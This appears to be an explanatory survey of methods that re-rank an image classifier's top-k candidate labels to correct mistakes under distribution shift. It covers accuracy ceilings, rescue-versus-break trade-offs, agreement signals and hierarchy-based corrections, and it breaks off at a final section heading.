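# Using agreement among top-ranked classes to correct neural network predictions under distribution shift

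## What can a second pass recover when the first choice is wrong?

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that scores every label on a fixed list for a given picture and returns the label with the highest score. When it mislabels an unfamiliar kind of picture, the correct label often has the second or third highest score. Several methods try to use this by taking the few labels with the highest scores, doing further computation on the same image, and keeping or replacing the original answer depending on how well the top labels, or repeated rankings of them, support one answer.

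These methods have no standard name. Some belong to *test-time adaptation*, which means changing a model or its predictions during use, usually from unlabelled test data. Others leave the model unchanged and work only on its list of scores.

### One image, from scores to candidates

Take a classifier with just five labels and show it a cartoon of a violin. The last layer of the network gives each label a raw score, called a *logit*. A function called *softmax* then turns the logits into probabilities:

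$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of label $i$. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to one. With some invented logits:

| Label | Logit | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| cello | 4.0 | 54.60 | 51.8% |
| violin | 3.6 | 36.60 | 34.7% |
| banjo | 2.1 | 8.17 | 7.8% |
| acoustic guitar | 1.5 | 4.48 | 4.3% |
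| bow | 0.4 | 1.49 | 1.4% |

The *first choice* (top-1) is "cello", and the classifier's *confidence* in it is 51.8%. The *candidate set* (top-k) is the k labels with the highest scores, so for k = 3 it is cello, violin and banjo. The first choice is wrong, but the correct label is one of the other two.

Softmax preserves the order of the labels, and their relative probabilities depend only on the differences between their logits. Cello's logit is 0.4 higher than violin's, so cello is $e^{0.4} \approx 1.49$ times as probable, whatever the other three logits are. Any further evidence that raises violin's logit relative to cello's by more than 0.4 therefore corrects the answer, provided it doesn't also push banjo above both.

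Many of the experiments below use CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on pictures and their captions. CLIP turns the image and each label's name into lists of numbers, or vectors, and scores each label by how closely its vector points in the same direction as the image's. It can therefore work "zero-shot", with a list of labels it wasn't trained to tell apart. Ranking the labels and picking the top k work as they do above.

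### Two kinds of shift

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The probability of an image $x$ with label $y$ is $P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$, and either factor can change. $P(x \mid y)$ changes when the images of a class look different, such as when violins appear as cartoons instead of photographs. If the photographs look the same as before but violins start to outnumber cellos, $P(y)$ has changed because the classes occur with different frequencies.

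If only the class frequencies have changed and the new frequencies are known, the prediction can be corrected without a second look at the image. Suppose violins and cellos were equally common in training, but violins are now twice as common as cellos. Doubling the violin's 34.7% gives 69.4, which exceeds the cello's 51.8, so the prediction changes to violin. This assumes that the softmax probabilities are accurate, which is a strong assumption for a neural network. Reweighting can't correct for a change in appearance, because the scores themselves have become less reliable. That correction requires better evidence.

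Most test sets in this field change how the images look. Nearly all are based on ImageNet, whose standard validation set has 50,000 photographs, 50 for each of 1,000 classes. *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People* (Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari) describes how several of these variants were made, and *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* (Sabour, Khasahmadi and Zhao, 2026) describes the corruption sets.

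- ImageNet-C: the validation photographs with artificial damage such as noise or blur, in fifteen types at five severities.
- ImageNet-R: 30,000 cartoons, paintings, graffiti and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes.
- ImageNet-A: 7,500 unaltered photographs from 200 classes, all of which fooled earlier classifiers.
- ImageNet-V2: 10,000 new photographs of all 1,000 classes, from a rerun of ImageNet's own collection procedure.
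- ImageNet-Sketch: about 50 black-and-white sketches for each of the 1,000 classes.
- CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C: the same fifteen types of damage on tiny photographs, in 10 and 100 classes.
- PACS: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes.

Two of these sets mix kinds of shift, since the number of images per class also varies. Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari count 3 to 100 images per class in ImageNet-A and 51 to 430 in ImageNet-R, compared with 50 in every ImageNet class. Whether a set is shifted also depends on what the model has already seen. *LAION-C* (2025), which introduces a newer benchmark, points out that the older sets have become less challenging for models trained on web-scale data.

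### The ceiling

A method that only reorders k candidates can never return a label from outside the set. Oh, Kang and Ryu (2026), in *Efficient Test-time Adaptation through Candidate Verification and Divergence Shifts*, put this as a product:

$$\text{accuracy} = \text{Hit@}k \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{right label among the } k)$$

Hit@k, also known as top-k accuracy, is the share of images whose correct label is among the k candidates. Reordering the candidates can't correct an image whose label isn't among them, so accuracy after the second pass can't exceed Hit@k. The most that reordering can add is therefore the difference between Hit@k and top-1 accuracy.

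In *Improving Zero-shot Generalization and Robustness of Multi-modal Models*, Ge, Ren and colleagues (2022) found a large gap between CLIP's top-1 accuracy (64.2%) and top-5 accuracy (89.4%) on ordinary ImageNet. The right label was in the top five but not first for 12,605 of the 50,000 images, or 25.2%. For example, CLIP nearly always labeled images from the class "tusker" as another kind of elephant. For the remaining 10.6% of images, the right label was outside the top five, so no method that only reorders those five labels could recover it.

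The gap between top-1 and top-5 accuracy is an upper limit on what a second pass over the top five classes can recover, and the actual gain may be smaller. Ge and colleagues' own correction, which rewrites the candidates' names using broader and narrower categories, raised top-1 accuracy by 3.6 points, about a seventh of the gap. Part of the gap also exists only because images with several correct labels inflate top-5 accuracy.

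Newer models have higher top-1 accuracy, which leaves less for a second pass to recover. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) reports 83–85% top-1 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet for CLIP's successors. Hugging Face's *timm documentation*, which covers a widely used library of image models, lists a classifier added in July 2025 with 84.8% top-1 and 97.1% top-5 accuracy. The 12.3-point gap between the two is about half of CLIP's.

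Papers mostly report top-1 accuracy on shifted sets, so top-5 figures for recent models are hard to find. The most useful measurements are Oh and colleagues' top-3 hit rates, though they are for the older CLIP models. The shares below are calculated from their figures for CLIP with the ViT-B/16 image network, a mid-sized vision transformer, which cuts the image into small square patches and processes them together. Some rows add up to 100.1 because of rounding.

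| Test set | Right label first | Right label second or third | Right label lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 69.7% | 18.4% | 11.9% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 63.2% | 19.7% | 17.2% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 49.4% | 20.4% | 30.2% |
| ImageNet-R | 78.0% | 12.3% | 9.7% |
| ImageNet-A | 50.9% | 23.3% | 25.9% |

(The ImageNet row starts well above Ge and colleagues' 64.2% for the same network. They gave CLIP bare class names. When they averaged over 80 phrasings of each name, they got 68.5%.)

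The first three rows are comparable because they use the same 1,000 classes. From ImageNet to ImageNet-Sketch, the share of correct first choices falls by 20.3 points, while the share of near misses rises by only 2.0. The other 18.3 points go to the last column, where the correct label is outside the top three and a three-label second pass cannot recover it. ImageNet-V2 shows a similar but smaller change, with 5.2 of the 6.5 points lost going to that column. Near misses are common under shift mainly because they were already common without it. The datasets contain different images, so we can't track a single image between columns, but the shares suggest that shift mostly produces errors that a small candidate set cannot correct.

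A quite different experiment supports the same conclusion. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) pasted cut-out objects onto backgrounds that matched them less and less, then sorted a vision transformer's mistakes by what its individual patches indicated. When many patches pointed to the right class despite the wrong final answer, the right label was in the top five 98.7% of the time, at a median rank of 2. When hardly any patches did, it was in the top five only 37% of the time, at a median rank of 9. This second kind of mistake accounted for most of the accuracy lost as the backgrounds matched the objects less.

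Considering more candidates raises the maximum accuracy a second pass can reach, which is trivially 100% with all 1,000 labels included, but each extra candidate also adds a way to be wrong. Oh and colleagues found little improvement beyond k = 3 candidates. Letting k grow to as many as 5 or 8 on uncertain images added 0.18 to 0.24 points, averaged over eleven datasets.

### Rescues and breaks

The gap between top-1 and top-k accuracy measures how many errors a method might fix, but not how many correct predictions it might ruin. A *second pass* is any further computation on the same image that may replace the first choice, and the *gate* is the rule for when it may do so. A *rescue* is a wrong first choice that the second pass corrects, and a *break* is a right first choice that it makes wrong. *Net gain* is rescues minus breaks, as a share of all images tested. It equals the change in accuracy,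 because swapping one wrong label for another doesn't affect the score.

In a hypothetical set of 100 images that roughly follows CLIP's proportions, the right label ranks first for 64 images, second to fifth for 25, and lower for 11.

| Rule | Rescues (of 25) | Breaks (of 64) | Right afterwards | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second pass | 0 | 0 | 64 | 0 |
| Perfect reordering | 25 | 0 | 89 | +25 points |
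| Second pass on every image | 12 | 16 | 60 | −4 points |
| Second pass behind a strict gate | 6 | 2 | 68 | +4 points |

The ungated rule rescues nearly half of everything it possibly could, twice as many images as the cautious one, and still leaves the classifier worse off than before. It does so even though it breaks only a quarter of the right answers, because there are so many more right answers to break. In general, if $a$ is top-1 accuracy, $h$ is the hit rate, $r$ is the fraction of reachable errors rescued and $b$ is the fraction of right answers broken, then

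$$\text{net gain} = (h - a)\,r - a\,b$$

The second pass raises accuracy only if the break rate $b$ stays below $r(h-a)/a$. That limit is about two-fifths of the rescue rate for the 100 images above, and about a seventh for the 2025 classifier with 84.8% top-1 and 97.1% top-5 accuracy. A better classifier is harder to improve this way because it leaves fewer errors to rescue and more correct predictions to break.

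Test-Time Correction, a method by Oh and colleagues that re-ranks CLIP's top three labels, fixes some predictions but makes some correct ones wrong. Their figures for ImageNet and its four variants in the table of hit rates imply that, for every 100 images with the right label in the top three, the method fixed about 5.5 predictions and introduced about 3.6 new errors. The new errors therefore cancelled roughly two-thirds of the fixes. The net gain was 3.0 points on ImageNet-Sketch, but only 0.6 on ImageNet-R.

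With an older and weaker image network, ResNet-50, the same method lost ground on ImageNet-A. Accuracy there went from 23.8% to 23.4%, about 30 images out of 7,500. (The paper's main results table shows a small gain in that spot, because it compares the 23.4% with a lower baseline of 22.8%. The loss appears when one works from the hit rates in the appendix.)

When class frequencies change, average accuracy can hide the same trade-off. Oh and colleagues also ran an ImageNet experiment in which the most common classes appeared about six times as often as the rarest. With ViT-B/16, accuracy on the rarest fifth of classes rose by 2.0 points, but overall accuracy fell by 0.08 points, so breaks must have outnumbered rescues among the other classes.

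Bersch and colleagues' experiment gives the clearest measure of how much a gate can help. Their second pass can only swap the first and second choices, and it does so only if the two logits are close, the patches supporting the runner-up form the more compact cluster, and the two labels are not close in meaning. On 75,000 pasted images, the rule corrected 4,277 of the mistakes in which many patches had supported the right class, and it made 456 right answers wrong. Including other kinds of mistakes it corrected, the net gain was 5.7 points. Looser versions corrected more mistakes but also introduced more. The authors chose the thresholds on the same images they scored, so 5.7 points probably overstates the gain, and they present the rule as a diagnostic probe, not a method to deploy. Still, the same fixed rule also produced net gains on four other vision transformers.

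## What does it mean for the top-ranked classes to agree?

The *agreement signal* is the support for one answer among the candidates. Researchers measure it in three ways that are easy to confuse. They add up the scores of candidates with related meanings, such as violin and cello; they check whether the ranking stays the same when the image, the label wording or the model changes; or they gather separate evidence and count how much of it supports each candidate. The three measures can lead to three different labels for the same image.

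For example, the five-label classifier might assign these invented probabilities to a pencil sketch of a cello: banjo 40%, violin 30%, cello 22%, acoustic guitar 6% and bow 2%. The top-ranked label is wrong, and the correct label is third.

### Related meanings

The usual measure here is the total probability of a *superclass* $S$, a broader category containing several labels:

$$P(S \mid x) = \sum_{y \in S} p_y$$

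The classifier gives the bowed instruments, violin and cello, a total probability of 52% and the plucked instruments, banjo and acoustic guitar, a total of 46%, even though its top-ranked label is a plucked instrument. A rule that picks the superclass with the highest total, and then the highest-scoring label within it, changes the answer to violin.

*Hierarchical Selective Classification* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2024) uses the same sum to give a broader answer when a classifier is unsure. In its hypothetical example, a model looks at a brain scan and gives three subtypes of malignant tumour a probability of 0.33 each. The total of 0.99 for "malignant" is useful but doesn't help to choose between the subtypes. The sketch has the same problem. Adding cello's probability to violin's makes "bowed instrument" more likely, but violin still ranks above cello.

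The totals also depend on the network's overall confidence. Goren and colleagues first apply temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number so that the probabilities better match the network's real accuracy. This scaling never changes the first choice, but it can change which superclass has the highest total. If the logits for the sketch were twice as large, banjo would have 53% and plucked instruments would total 54%, against 46% for bowed ones, so an overconfident network would keep the wrong answer.

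Another way to measure relatedness is distance in a tree of labels. Shi, Gare and colleagues (2024), in *LCA-on-the-Line*, use the lowest common ancestor (LCA), the narrowest category that contains both labels:

$$D(y', y) = f(y) - f(\mathrm{LCA}(y, y'))$$

Here $f$ can be a category's depth in the tree. If violin is at depth 3, "bowed instrument" at depth 2 and "stringed instrument" at depth 1, then cello is at distance 1 from violin and banjo at distance 2.

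These distances depend on how the tree was built. ImageNet's categories come from WordNet, a dictionary-like database in which some categories have several parents. To get a tree, *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) keeps only the longest path from each label to the top, which cuts the number of categories from 1,860 to 1,816. A different pruning rule could put some labels closer together or further apart.

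### Stable rankings

A *view* is an altered copy of an image, such as a crop or a blurred version. If $A$ and $B$ are the candidate sets for two views, each with k labels, their overlap is

$$O(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{k}$$

Two sets of three labels that have two labels in common have an overlap of 2/3, or about 0.67. *Link Prediction or Perdition* (2026) uses this measure to compare repeated training runs of models that fill gaps in databases of facts, and it can also compare views, prompts or image classifiers. A common alternative, the Jaccard index, divides the number of shared labels by the number of distinct labels across both sets, which gives 2/4 = 0.5 for the same pair. When all sets are the same size, the two measures always rank pairs in the same order.

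Overlap and the Jaccard index can differ if the sets vary in size, for example if each set contains every label above some probability. *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (2026) uses a version of overlap that gives the maximum score whenever the larger set contains the smaller one. The Jaccard index still gives a lower score when there are extra labels, and it was noticeably stricter in practice.

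Suppose the sketch and three altered copies give these candidate sets:

| View | First | Second | Third | Overlap with original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | banjo | violin | cello | – |
| Mirrored | banjo | violin | cello | 1.00 |
| Blurred | banjo | cello | acoustic guitar | 0.67 |
| Cropped | banjo | violin | acoustic guitar | 0.67 |

The average overlap is 0.78. It measures the stability of the whole set but doesn't show which label to choose. That requires counting how often each label appears. Banjo is in all four sets and ranks first in each, so a rule based on stability keeps it.

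Overlap also ignores order. If the mirrored copy had ranked cello first and banjo third, its overlap with the original would still be 1. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) therefore consider only the top-ranked class. Their *label stability* is the share of altered copies that keep the original's top-ranked class, which is 3 out of 3 for the sketch.

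Stability partly repeats information from the first pass, because a class with a clear lead is stable mainly due to that lead. Kalita and Singh prove that an alteration can change the first choice only if the gap between the top two logits is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the distance the alteration moves the logits. Banjo's lead over violin is $\ln(40/30) \approx 0.29$, so an alteration that moves the logits by less than about 0.2 can't change the first choice. On undamaged images, Kalita and Singh's consistency score, which combines label stability with changes in confidence, was worse at spotting mistakes than confidence alone in every family of models they tested. The score did add information on images with artificial noise, where confidence had become misleading.

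Agreement can also be measured between models. Researchers have used the rate at which two classifiers disagree on the top-ranked class to estimate accuracy on unlabelled, shifted data, and *Beyond Top-Class Agreement* (2023) extends the comparison to the classifiers' full lists of probabilities. These methods estimate how many predictions in a test set are wrong but don't correct them.

### Separate evidence

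With $M$ sources of evidence, each favouring one candidate, the support for label $y$ is

$$V(y) = \frac{\text{number of sources that favour } y}{M}$$

For the sketch, the sources could be a comparison with stored pictures of each instrument, a comparison with written descriptions, and a second network trained differently. If both comparisons favour cello and the second network favours violin, cello has 2/3 of the support, violin has 1/3 and banjo has none, so the answer changes to cello.

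Existing methods often add up scores instead of counting votes. Test-Time Correction, from Oh and colleagues, compares the image with stored features for each candidate class and picks the class that fits best. *UTS at PsyDefDetect* (2026), a text classification system, does count votes for one type of correction, replacing a label only if at least three of six sources agree.

The value of such a count depends on whether the sources make the same mistakes. Suppose three sources choose between two candidates, and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time, but if they always err together, it is right 70% of the time, no better than a single source. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) proves more generally that a vote between models can go wrong only on inputs where at least half of them share an error. Views of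 one image are weak as separate evidence because one network scores them all, so any bias in it affects every view.

### Three answers from one list

| Label | Probability | Superclass total | In how many candidate sets | Support from separate evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| banjo | 40% | 46% | 4 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| violin | 30% | 52% | 3 of 4 | 1 of 3 |
| cello | 22% | 52% | 3 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
| acoustic guitar | 6% | 46% | 2 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
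| bow | 2% | 2% | 0 of 4 | 0 of 3 |

Related meanings favour violin, stability favours banjo and separate evidence favours cello. Cello is right only because the sketch in this example is of a cello. If the sketch had been of a banjo and the numbers were the same, keeping the first choice would have been best.

No published method seems to correct predictions under distribution shift using a signal it calls consensus among the top-k classes. The closest match in wording is *CARE* (2026), which looks for classes that two models both place in their top k. If each model independently includes the right class 90% of the time and a given wrong class 20% of the time, both include the right class 81% of the time and the wrong one only 4% of the time. But CARE uses this agreement to learn from training data with wrong labels, not to correct predictions at test time. *Leveraging Test Time Consensus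 Prediction for Robustness Against Unseen Noise* (2022) does work at test time, but its "consensus" is a majority vote between successive updates of one model, which is a form of stability.

### Why lower ranks carry information

A network's ranking of the wrong labels follows the similarities between classes, even though the training labels usually identify only the right class. This happens because classes that share visual features get similar scores. Researchers call this *dark knowledge*. *Deep Probabilistic Supervision for Image Classification* (2025) averaged a network's predictions for each class of CIFAR-10 and found links between the animals, and also between birds and airplanes.

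These patterns recur across networks. *Exploring Dark Knowledge under Various Teacher Capacities and Addressing Capacity Mismatch* (2024) found that networks of different sizes largely agree on which classes are alike. The patterns also resemble the mistakes networks make. In *What Do Students Learn?* (2026), one network's average probabilities for the wrong classes roughly matched how often another network confused those classes, though the exact values differed. Networks confuse the classes they score alike, which helps explain why the right label is so often second.

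The runner-up can also show which features a network relies on. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a network that recognises ostriches by their long legs and necks will tend to confuse them with flamingos or cranes, while one that relies on the grass in the background may answer "lion". Across 75 models, those whose mistakes on ordinary ImageNet were closer to the right label in the tree tended to be more accurate on five shifted test sets. This result compares whole models and doesn't show that the runner-up is right for any particular image.

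Most of the useful information is near the top of the ranked list of classes. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) trained a small module to correct a network's confidence on a 200-class dataset. The module scored 0.74 on the paper's own quality measure when it used only the top probability, 0.78 with the top two, five or ten, and 0.76 with all 200. The unlikely classes seem to have added mostly noise.

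The typical order of the top-ranked classes is less useful for correcting a label than departures from that order. If violin nearly always ranks second for pictures of cellos, seeing it ranked second again is no reason to doubt the label "cello", but an unusually high score for violin might be.

### Class order as a sign of unknown classes

Two related methods use the typical order for out-of-distribution detection, which means flagging images whose true class isn't one of the network's classes. *ExCeL* (Karunanayake, Seneviratne and Chawla, 2023) takes the training images that a network classifies correctly and records, for each class, how often every other class appears at each rank. For elephant images in CIFAR-100, "bear" ranks second, third and fourth about 8% of the time each, compared with about 1% by chance.

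ExCeL then gives a new image points for how well its class ranking matches the table for its top-ranked class. With 100 classes and the paper's settings, a class adds about 0.10 points if it appears at that rank in at least 5% of the training images, adds or subtracts 0.01 if it appears there less often, and subtracts about 0.10 if it never does. ExCeL sums the points over all ranks and combines the total with the highest logit, using weights of 0.8 and 0.2. A low combined score suggests an unknown class.

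Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues (2026), in *RankOOD*, go further and train the network to produce a fixed order. (The paper first appeared in November 2025 and was then accepted at CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference. An intermediate method, *CRAFT*, had fine-tuned existing networks to sharpen their rank patterns.) RankOOD first turns each class's table into one standard order, choosing a different class for each rank so that the total probability is as high as possible. It then trains a new network to give the right label and also to make that order likely:

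$$P(\pi) = \prod_{i} \frac{e^{z_{\pi_i}}}{\sum_{j \ge i} e^{z_{\pi_j}}}$$

where $\pi_i$ is the class at rank $i$. The formula, known as the Plackett–Luce model, fills the ranks one at a time, applying softmax to the classes that remain. For the sketch, the order banjo, violin, cello, acoustic guitar, bow has probability 40/100 × 30/60 × 22/30 × 6/8 = 0.11. At test time, RankOOD's score penalises images that break the expected order or whose logits differ from those of typical training images.

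The table shows the share of unknown-class images that each method wrongly accepts when it is set to accept 95% of known-class images, so lower is better. "Near" unknowns resemble the known classes, while "far" ones, such as textures, mostly don't.

| Known classes | Unknown images | Highest logit alone | ExCeL | RankOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | far | 56.7% | 52.2% | 47.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 55.5% | 55.2% | 52.6% |
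| 200 ImageNet classes | far | 34.0% | 28.5% | 27.7% |
| 200 ImageNet classes | near | 59.8% | 57.9% | 50.1% |

ExCeL helps with far unknowns but much less with near ones, whose rankings look more like those of known classes. RankOOD does better, but on the 200 ImageNet classes it still accepted 50.1% of near unknowns, compared with 52.3% for the best competitor. Its headline 4.3% reduction is the relative difference between those rates. The supplement to *RankOOD* attributes most of the gain to the new training rather than to the score based on class order. After that training, ordinary scores such as the highest logit did about as well.

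Even a perfect detector of unknown classes wouldn't show which known label is right. If the network's top prediction is "banjo" and the classes below it are in an unusual order, the image could show something outside the known classes, or it could show a cello drawn in an unfamiliar style. ExCeL's tables can't be compared to decide between candidate labels, because they come only from images the network got right. Cello's table always has cello in first place, so it doesn't show what a ranking looks like when cello comes third.

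Correcting predictions among known classes requires information about the network's errors. *Label Distribution Shift-Aware Prediction Refinement for Test-Time Adaptation* introduces DART, which trains a small module on patterns of confusion between classes and uses it to revise predictions when class frequencies change. DART raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by 5–18% under such changes.

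## How can relations between the candidate labels change the answer?

A tree of categories can correct a prediction only if it adds information that the original scores lack. CLIP scores an image against each label's name, and some ImageNet names are much vaguer than others, so better wording can add such information. Most ImageNet photographs labeled "balloon" show hot-air balloons, which CLIP tends to call airships. It also labels about 90% of screws "metal nail", perhaps because the correct label doesn't mention metal.

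### Rewriting the candidates' names

Ge and colleagues rewrite the names of the top five labels only when the top prediction for an image looks unreliable. The method needs no training and has three steps.

1. Flag the doubtful images. CLIP labels each image using bare class names, then using 40 stock phrasings such as "a photo of a big balloon", then 40 others, then all 80 together. It also labels a mirrored copy. If any of these runs changes the first choice, the image goes on to the next step. Otherwise the first choice stands.
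2. Extend the names. Each of the five labels gets the name of its parent category in WordNet, so "tusker" becomes "tusker which is a kind of elephant". If WordNet lists narrower categories under a label, each one supplies an alternative name, such as "hot-air balloon" for "balloon".
3. Rescore. CLIP compares the image with all the new names, and each label keeps the score of its best one:

$$\text{logit}(x, c) = \max\{\,s(x, [c; p]),\; s(x, [c_1; p]),\; \dots,\; s(x, [c_r; p])\,\}$$

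Here $s$ is CLIP's similarity score, $p$ is the parent of label $c$, and $c_1$ to $c_r$ are the narrower categories under $c$. The label with the highest new score becomes the answer.

Ge and colleagues had to prune WordNet before this worked. They removed parents that are too abstract to help, such as "physical entity", and words that are probably rare in CLIP's training data, such as "anthozoan", the parent of "sea anemone".

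The table gives their results for CLIP with the ViT-B/16 network. The results in the last two columns use an average over the 80 phrasings instead of bare class names.

| Test set | Flagged images, before and after | All images, before and after | 80 phrasings, no tree | 80 phrasings plus tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 21.58% → 38.71% | 64.18% → 67.78% | 68.48% | 68.86% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 17.77% → 32.50% | 58.06% → 61.07% | 62.02% | 62.00% |
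| ImageNet-R | 16.79% → 27.91% | 56.88% → 59.46% | 60.21% | 60.62% |
| ImageNet-A | 10.13% → 18.44% | 26.12% → 29.23% | 30.59% | 31.07% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 13.74% → 23.18% | 44.71% → 47.28% | 48.52% | 48.26% |

(Accuracy on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A is far below what Oh and colleagues report for the same network, probably because CLIP had to choose among all 1,000 labels here instead of the 200 in those sets.)

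The gate works well. On ImageNet, CLIP is right on only about a fifth of the images the gate flags, and using the new names nearly doubles that accuracy. The gain is 17 points among flagged images and 3.6 points overall, which implies that about 21% of all images are flagged. On ImageNet-A, the implied share is 37%. Across the four shifted sets, the overall gain is 2.6 to 3.1 points, a little less than on ordinary ImageNet.

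The fourth column is less encouraging for the tree, because averaging over the 80 phrasings without it beats the tree-based names on every set. Adding the tree to that average changes accuracy by between −0.26 and +0.48 points, and the two sets where accuracy falls are both shifted. Ge and colleagues regard the approaches as complementary, because only 55% of the images that either one corrected were corrected by both, but combining them adds little accuracy. Most of the benefit seems to come from repairing poor label text, which several kinds of rewording can do. The tree-based names take less computation, since CLIP uses them for only five labels per flagged image.

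Some corrections also compensate for overlapping classes in the dataset. Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) point out in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* that a tusker is any animal with tusks, so the class overlaps heavily with the two elephant classes. Changing "Asian elephant" to "tusker" can therefore raise the score without describing the picture any better.

Although this method uses a tree, it involves no voting among related labels. Each candidate gets a better name and then competes alone.

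### Multiplying by the parent's probability

Jain, Karthik and Gandhi (2023), in *Test-Time Amendment with a Coarse Classifier for Fine-Grained Classification*, let the category itself count as evidence. They train one network to recognise fine labels and another to recognise the parent categories, then multiply the two probabilities. They call this a Hierarchical Ensemble:

$$s_i = \frac{q_i \, r_{\text{parent}(i)}}{\sum_j q_j \, r_{\text{parent}(j)}}$$

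where $q_i$ is the fine network's probability for label $i$ and $r_{\text{parent}(i)}$ is the coarse network's probability for its parent.

Suppose the fine network gives rose 0.40, tulip 0.05, bus 0.35 and car 0.20, while the coarse network gives plant 0.2 and vehicle 0.8. Multiplying each fine score by the score of its coarse class gives 0.08, 0.01, 0.28 and 0.16, which add up to 0.53. Dividing each product by that sum gives the third column below. The last column repeats the calculation with the two coarse scores swapped.

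| Label | Fine network alone | With vehicle at 0.8 | With plant at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| rose | 40% | 15.1% | 68.1% |
| tulip | 5% | 1.9% | 8.5% |
| bus | 35% | 52.8% | 14.9% |
| car | 20% | 30.2% | 8.5% |

If the picture shows a bus and the coarse network ranks "vehicle" first, the method corrects the prediction. Jain and colleagues prove that whenever the coarse network ranks the right category first, the right label's probability cannot fall. The denominator is a weighted average of the coarse probabilities, so it can't exceed the largest of them, and dividing the largest by it gives a factor of at least 1. Here the factor is 0.8/0.53, or 1.51, which raises the probability of "bus" from 35% to 52.8%.

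The method can never change the order of two labels with the same parent, so raising the correct label's probability does not always correct the prediction. If the picture shows a car, for example, the probability of car rises from 20% to 30.2% but stays below that of bus, because the method multiplies both by 0.8.

The same condition also rules out breaks. A correct first choice already has the highest fine probability, so if its parent also has the highest coarse probability, no other product can overtake it. Breaks can therefore happen only on images whose category the coarse network gets wrong. If the picture shows a rose and the coarse network gives "vehicle" a probability of 0.8, the calculation in the third column changes the prediction from "rose" to "bus". If the picture shows a bus and "plant" gets 0.8, the first choice, "rose", was already wrong, but the classifier's confidence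 in it rises from 40% to 68.1%. A gate that accepts confident answers would then accept this mistake.

On ordinary test photographs, the gains were modest. Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 64.7% on iNaturalist-19, which has 1,010 species in 72 broader groups, and from 69.4% to 70.2% on a version of ImageNet with 608 labels and 201 parent classes. The gain was much larger when few photographs had species labels, because the coarse network had then trained on many more images than the species network. With ten labelled photographs per species and group labels for every training photograph, accuracy rose from 24.8% to 33.3%.

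Jain and colleagues also tried the method without a coarse network, computing each parent's probability by summing the fine probabilities below it. Accuracy then rose by 0.08 points on iNaturalist-19 and fell by 0.14 on the ImageNet set, so the tree alone contributed almost nothing to accuracy. The gain came from the coarse network. Any extra network might have produced some of it, since combining two separately trained classifiers often helps.

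Plaud, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2025), in *To Each Metric Its Decoding*, note that if a classifier's probabilities are correct, choosing the most probable label already gives the highest possible top-1 accuracy. In the example, the fine scores add up to 0.45 for plants and 0.55 for vehicles. Multiplying each label's score by its parent's total gives rose 0.180 and bus 0.193, so the answer changes from a label with a 40% chance of being right to one with a 35% chance. The tree-only version fails because it counts the same evidence twice, since rose's 0.40 already includes the chance that the picture shows a plant. The usual rule of probability multiplies the parent's 0.45 by rose's share *within* plants, 0.40/0.45, which returns the original 0.40.

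Under distribution shift the probabilities are often wrong, so a tree-based rule might help, but only if the broad category survives the shift better than the fine label. Jain and colleagues did not test shifted images. A network trained on broad categories can fail on the same unfamiliar images as one trained on fine labels. In *BREEDS* (2020), Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry trained networks to recognise broad categories from some of their members and tested them on others, as if a network had learned "dog" from poodles and terriers and was then tested on Dalmatians. Accuracy fell by more than 30% in most cases, while people doing a simpler version of the task lost little.

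### Related labels as rivals

In the cello sketch, adding up the scores of related labels favoured their shared category but didn't show which label was right. Only one of them can be the final answer, and the most closely related labels are often the hardest to tell apart.

Peychev and colleagues measured how often this happens. They sorted most of ImageNet's labels into 161 groups of 2 to 31 and checked the mistakes of 962 models, after setting aside answers that were arguably right. Confusions within a group, such as calling a French horn a cornet, accounted for up to 88% of the mistakes on living things and up to 50% on manufactured objects. These shares are high partly because the researchers grouped labels that an untrained person could mix up.

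A simpler experiment supports the same conclusion. In *What can we learn from misclassified ImageNet images?* (2022), a network sorted images into 10 broad groups with 96.5% accuracy, but a similar network choosing among the 253 labels in those groups was only 71.2% accurate. About 29% of the specific labels were wrong, compared with 3.5% of the broad groups, so knowing the correct group would still leave most of the labeling mistakes uncorrected.

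Skin lesions gave the opposite result. In *H²EDL*, Liu and Zhuang (2026) used 40 diagnoses grouped under four main categories. When they supplied the true main category and let their networks choose only within it, accuracy rose from about 57% to 79%. Category evidence can therefore correct many predictions, but only where the mistakes cross category boundaries. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether mistakes cross those boundaries or stay within them.

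Relations between labels in the same category can still help if they determine which labels need a closer comparison. *SoftRerank* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) does this for videos of 52 small movements, such as nodding or shaking the head. It trains an extra module to pick the right label from a short list that includes high-scoring wrong answers, other movements of the same body part and labels that the model often confuses with the right one. At test time, the module reranks the model's top few labels only when the model's confidence is low or its top two labels are close.

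They train the module on the model's wrong answers and on right answers with low confidence. A module trained only on mistakes could learn to change the model's answer every time, which would break many right ones. On the validation videos, the module raised accuracy from 73.3% to 74.7%. When the training data was also rebalanced, accuracy rose only 0.3 points, from 75.2% to 75.5%, but an average that weights every movement equally rose 3.0 points, so most of the benefit went to the rarer movements.

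### Large branches collect more votes

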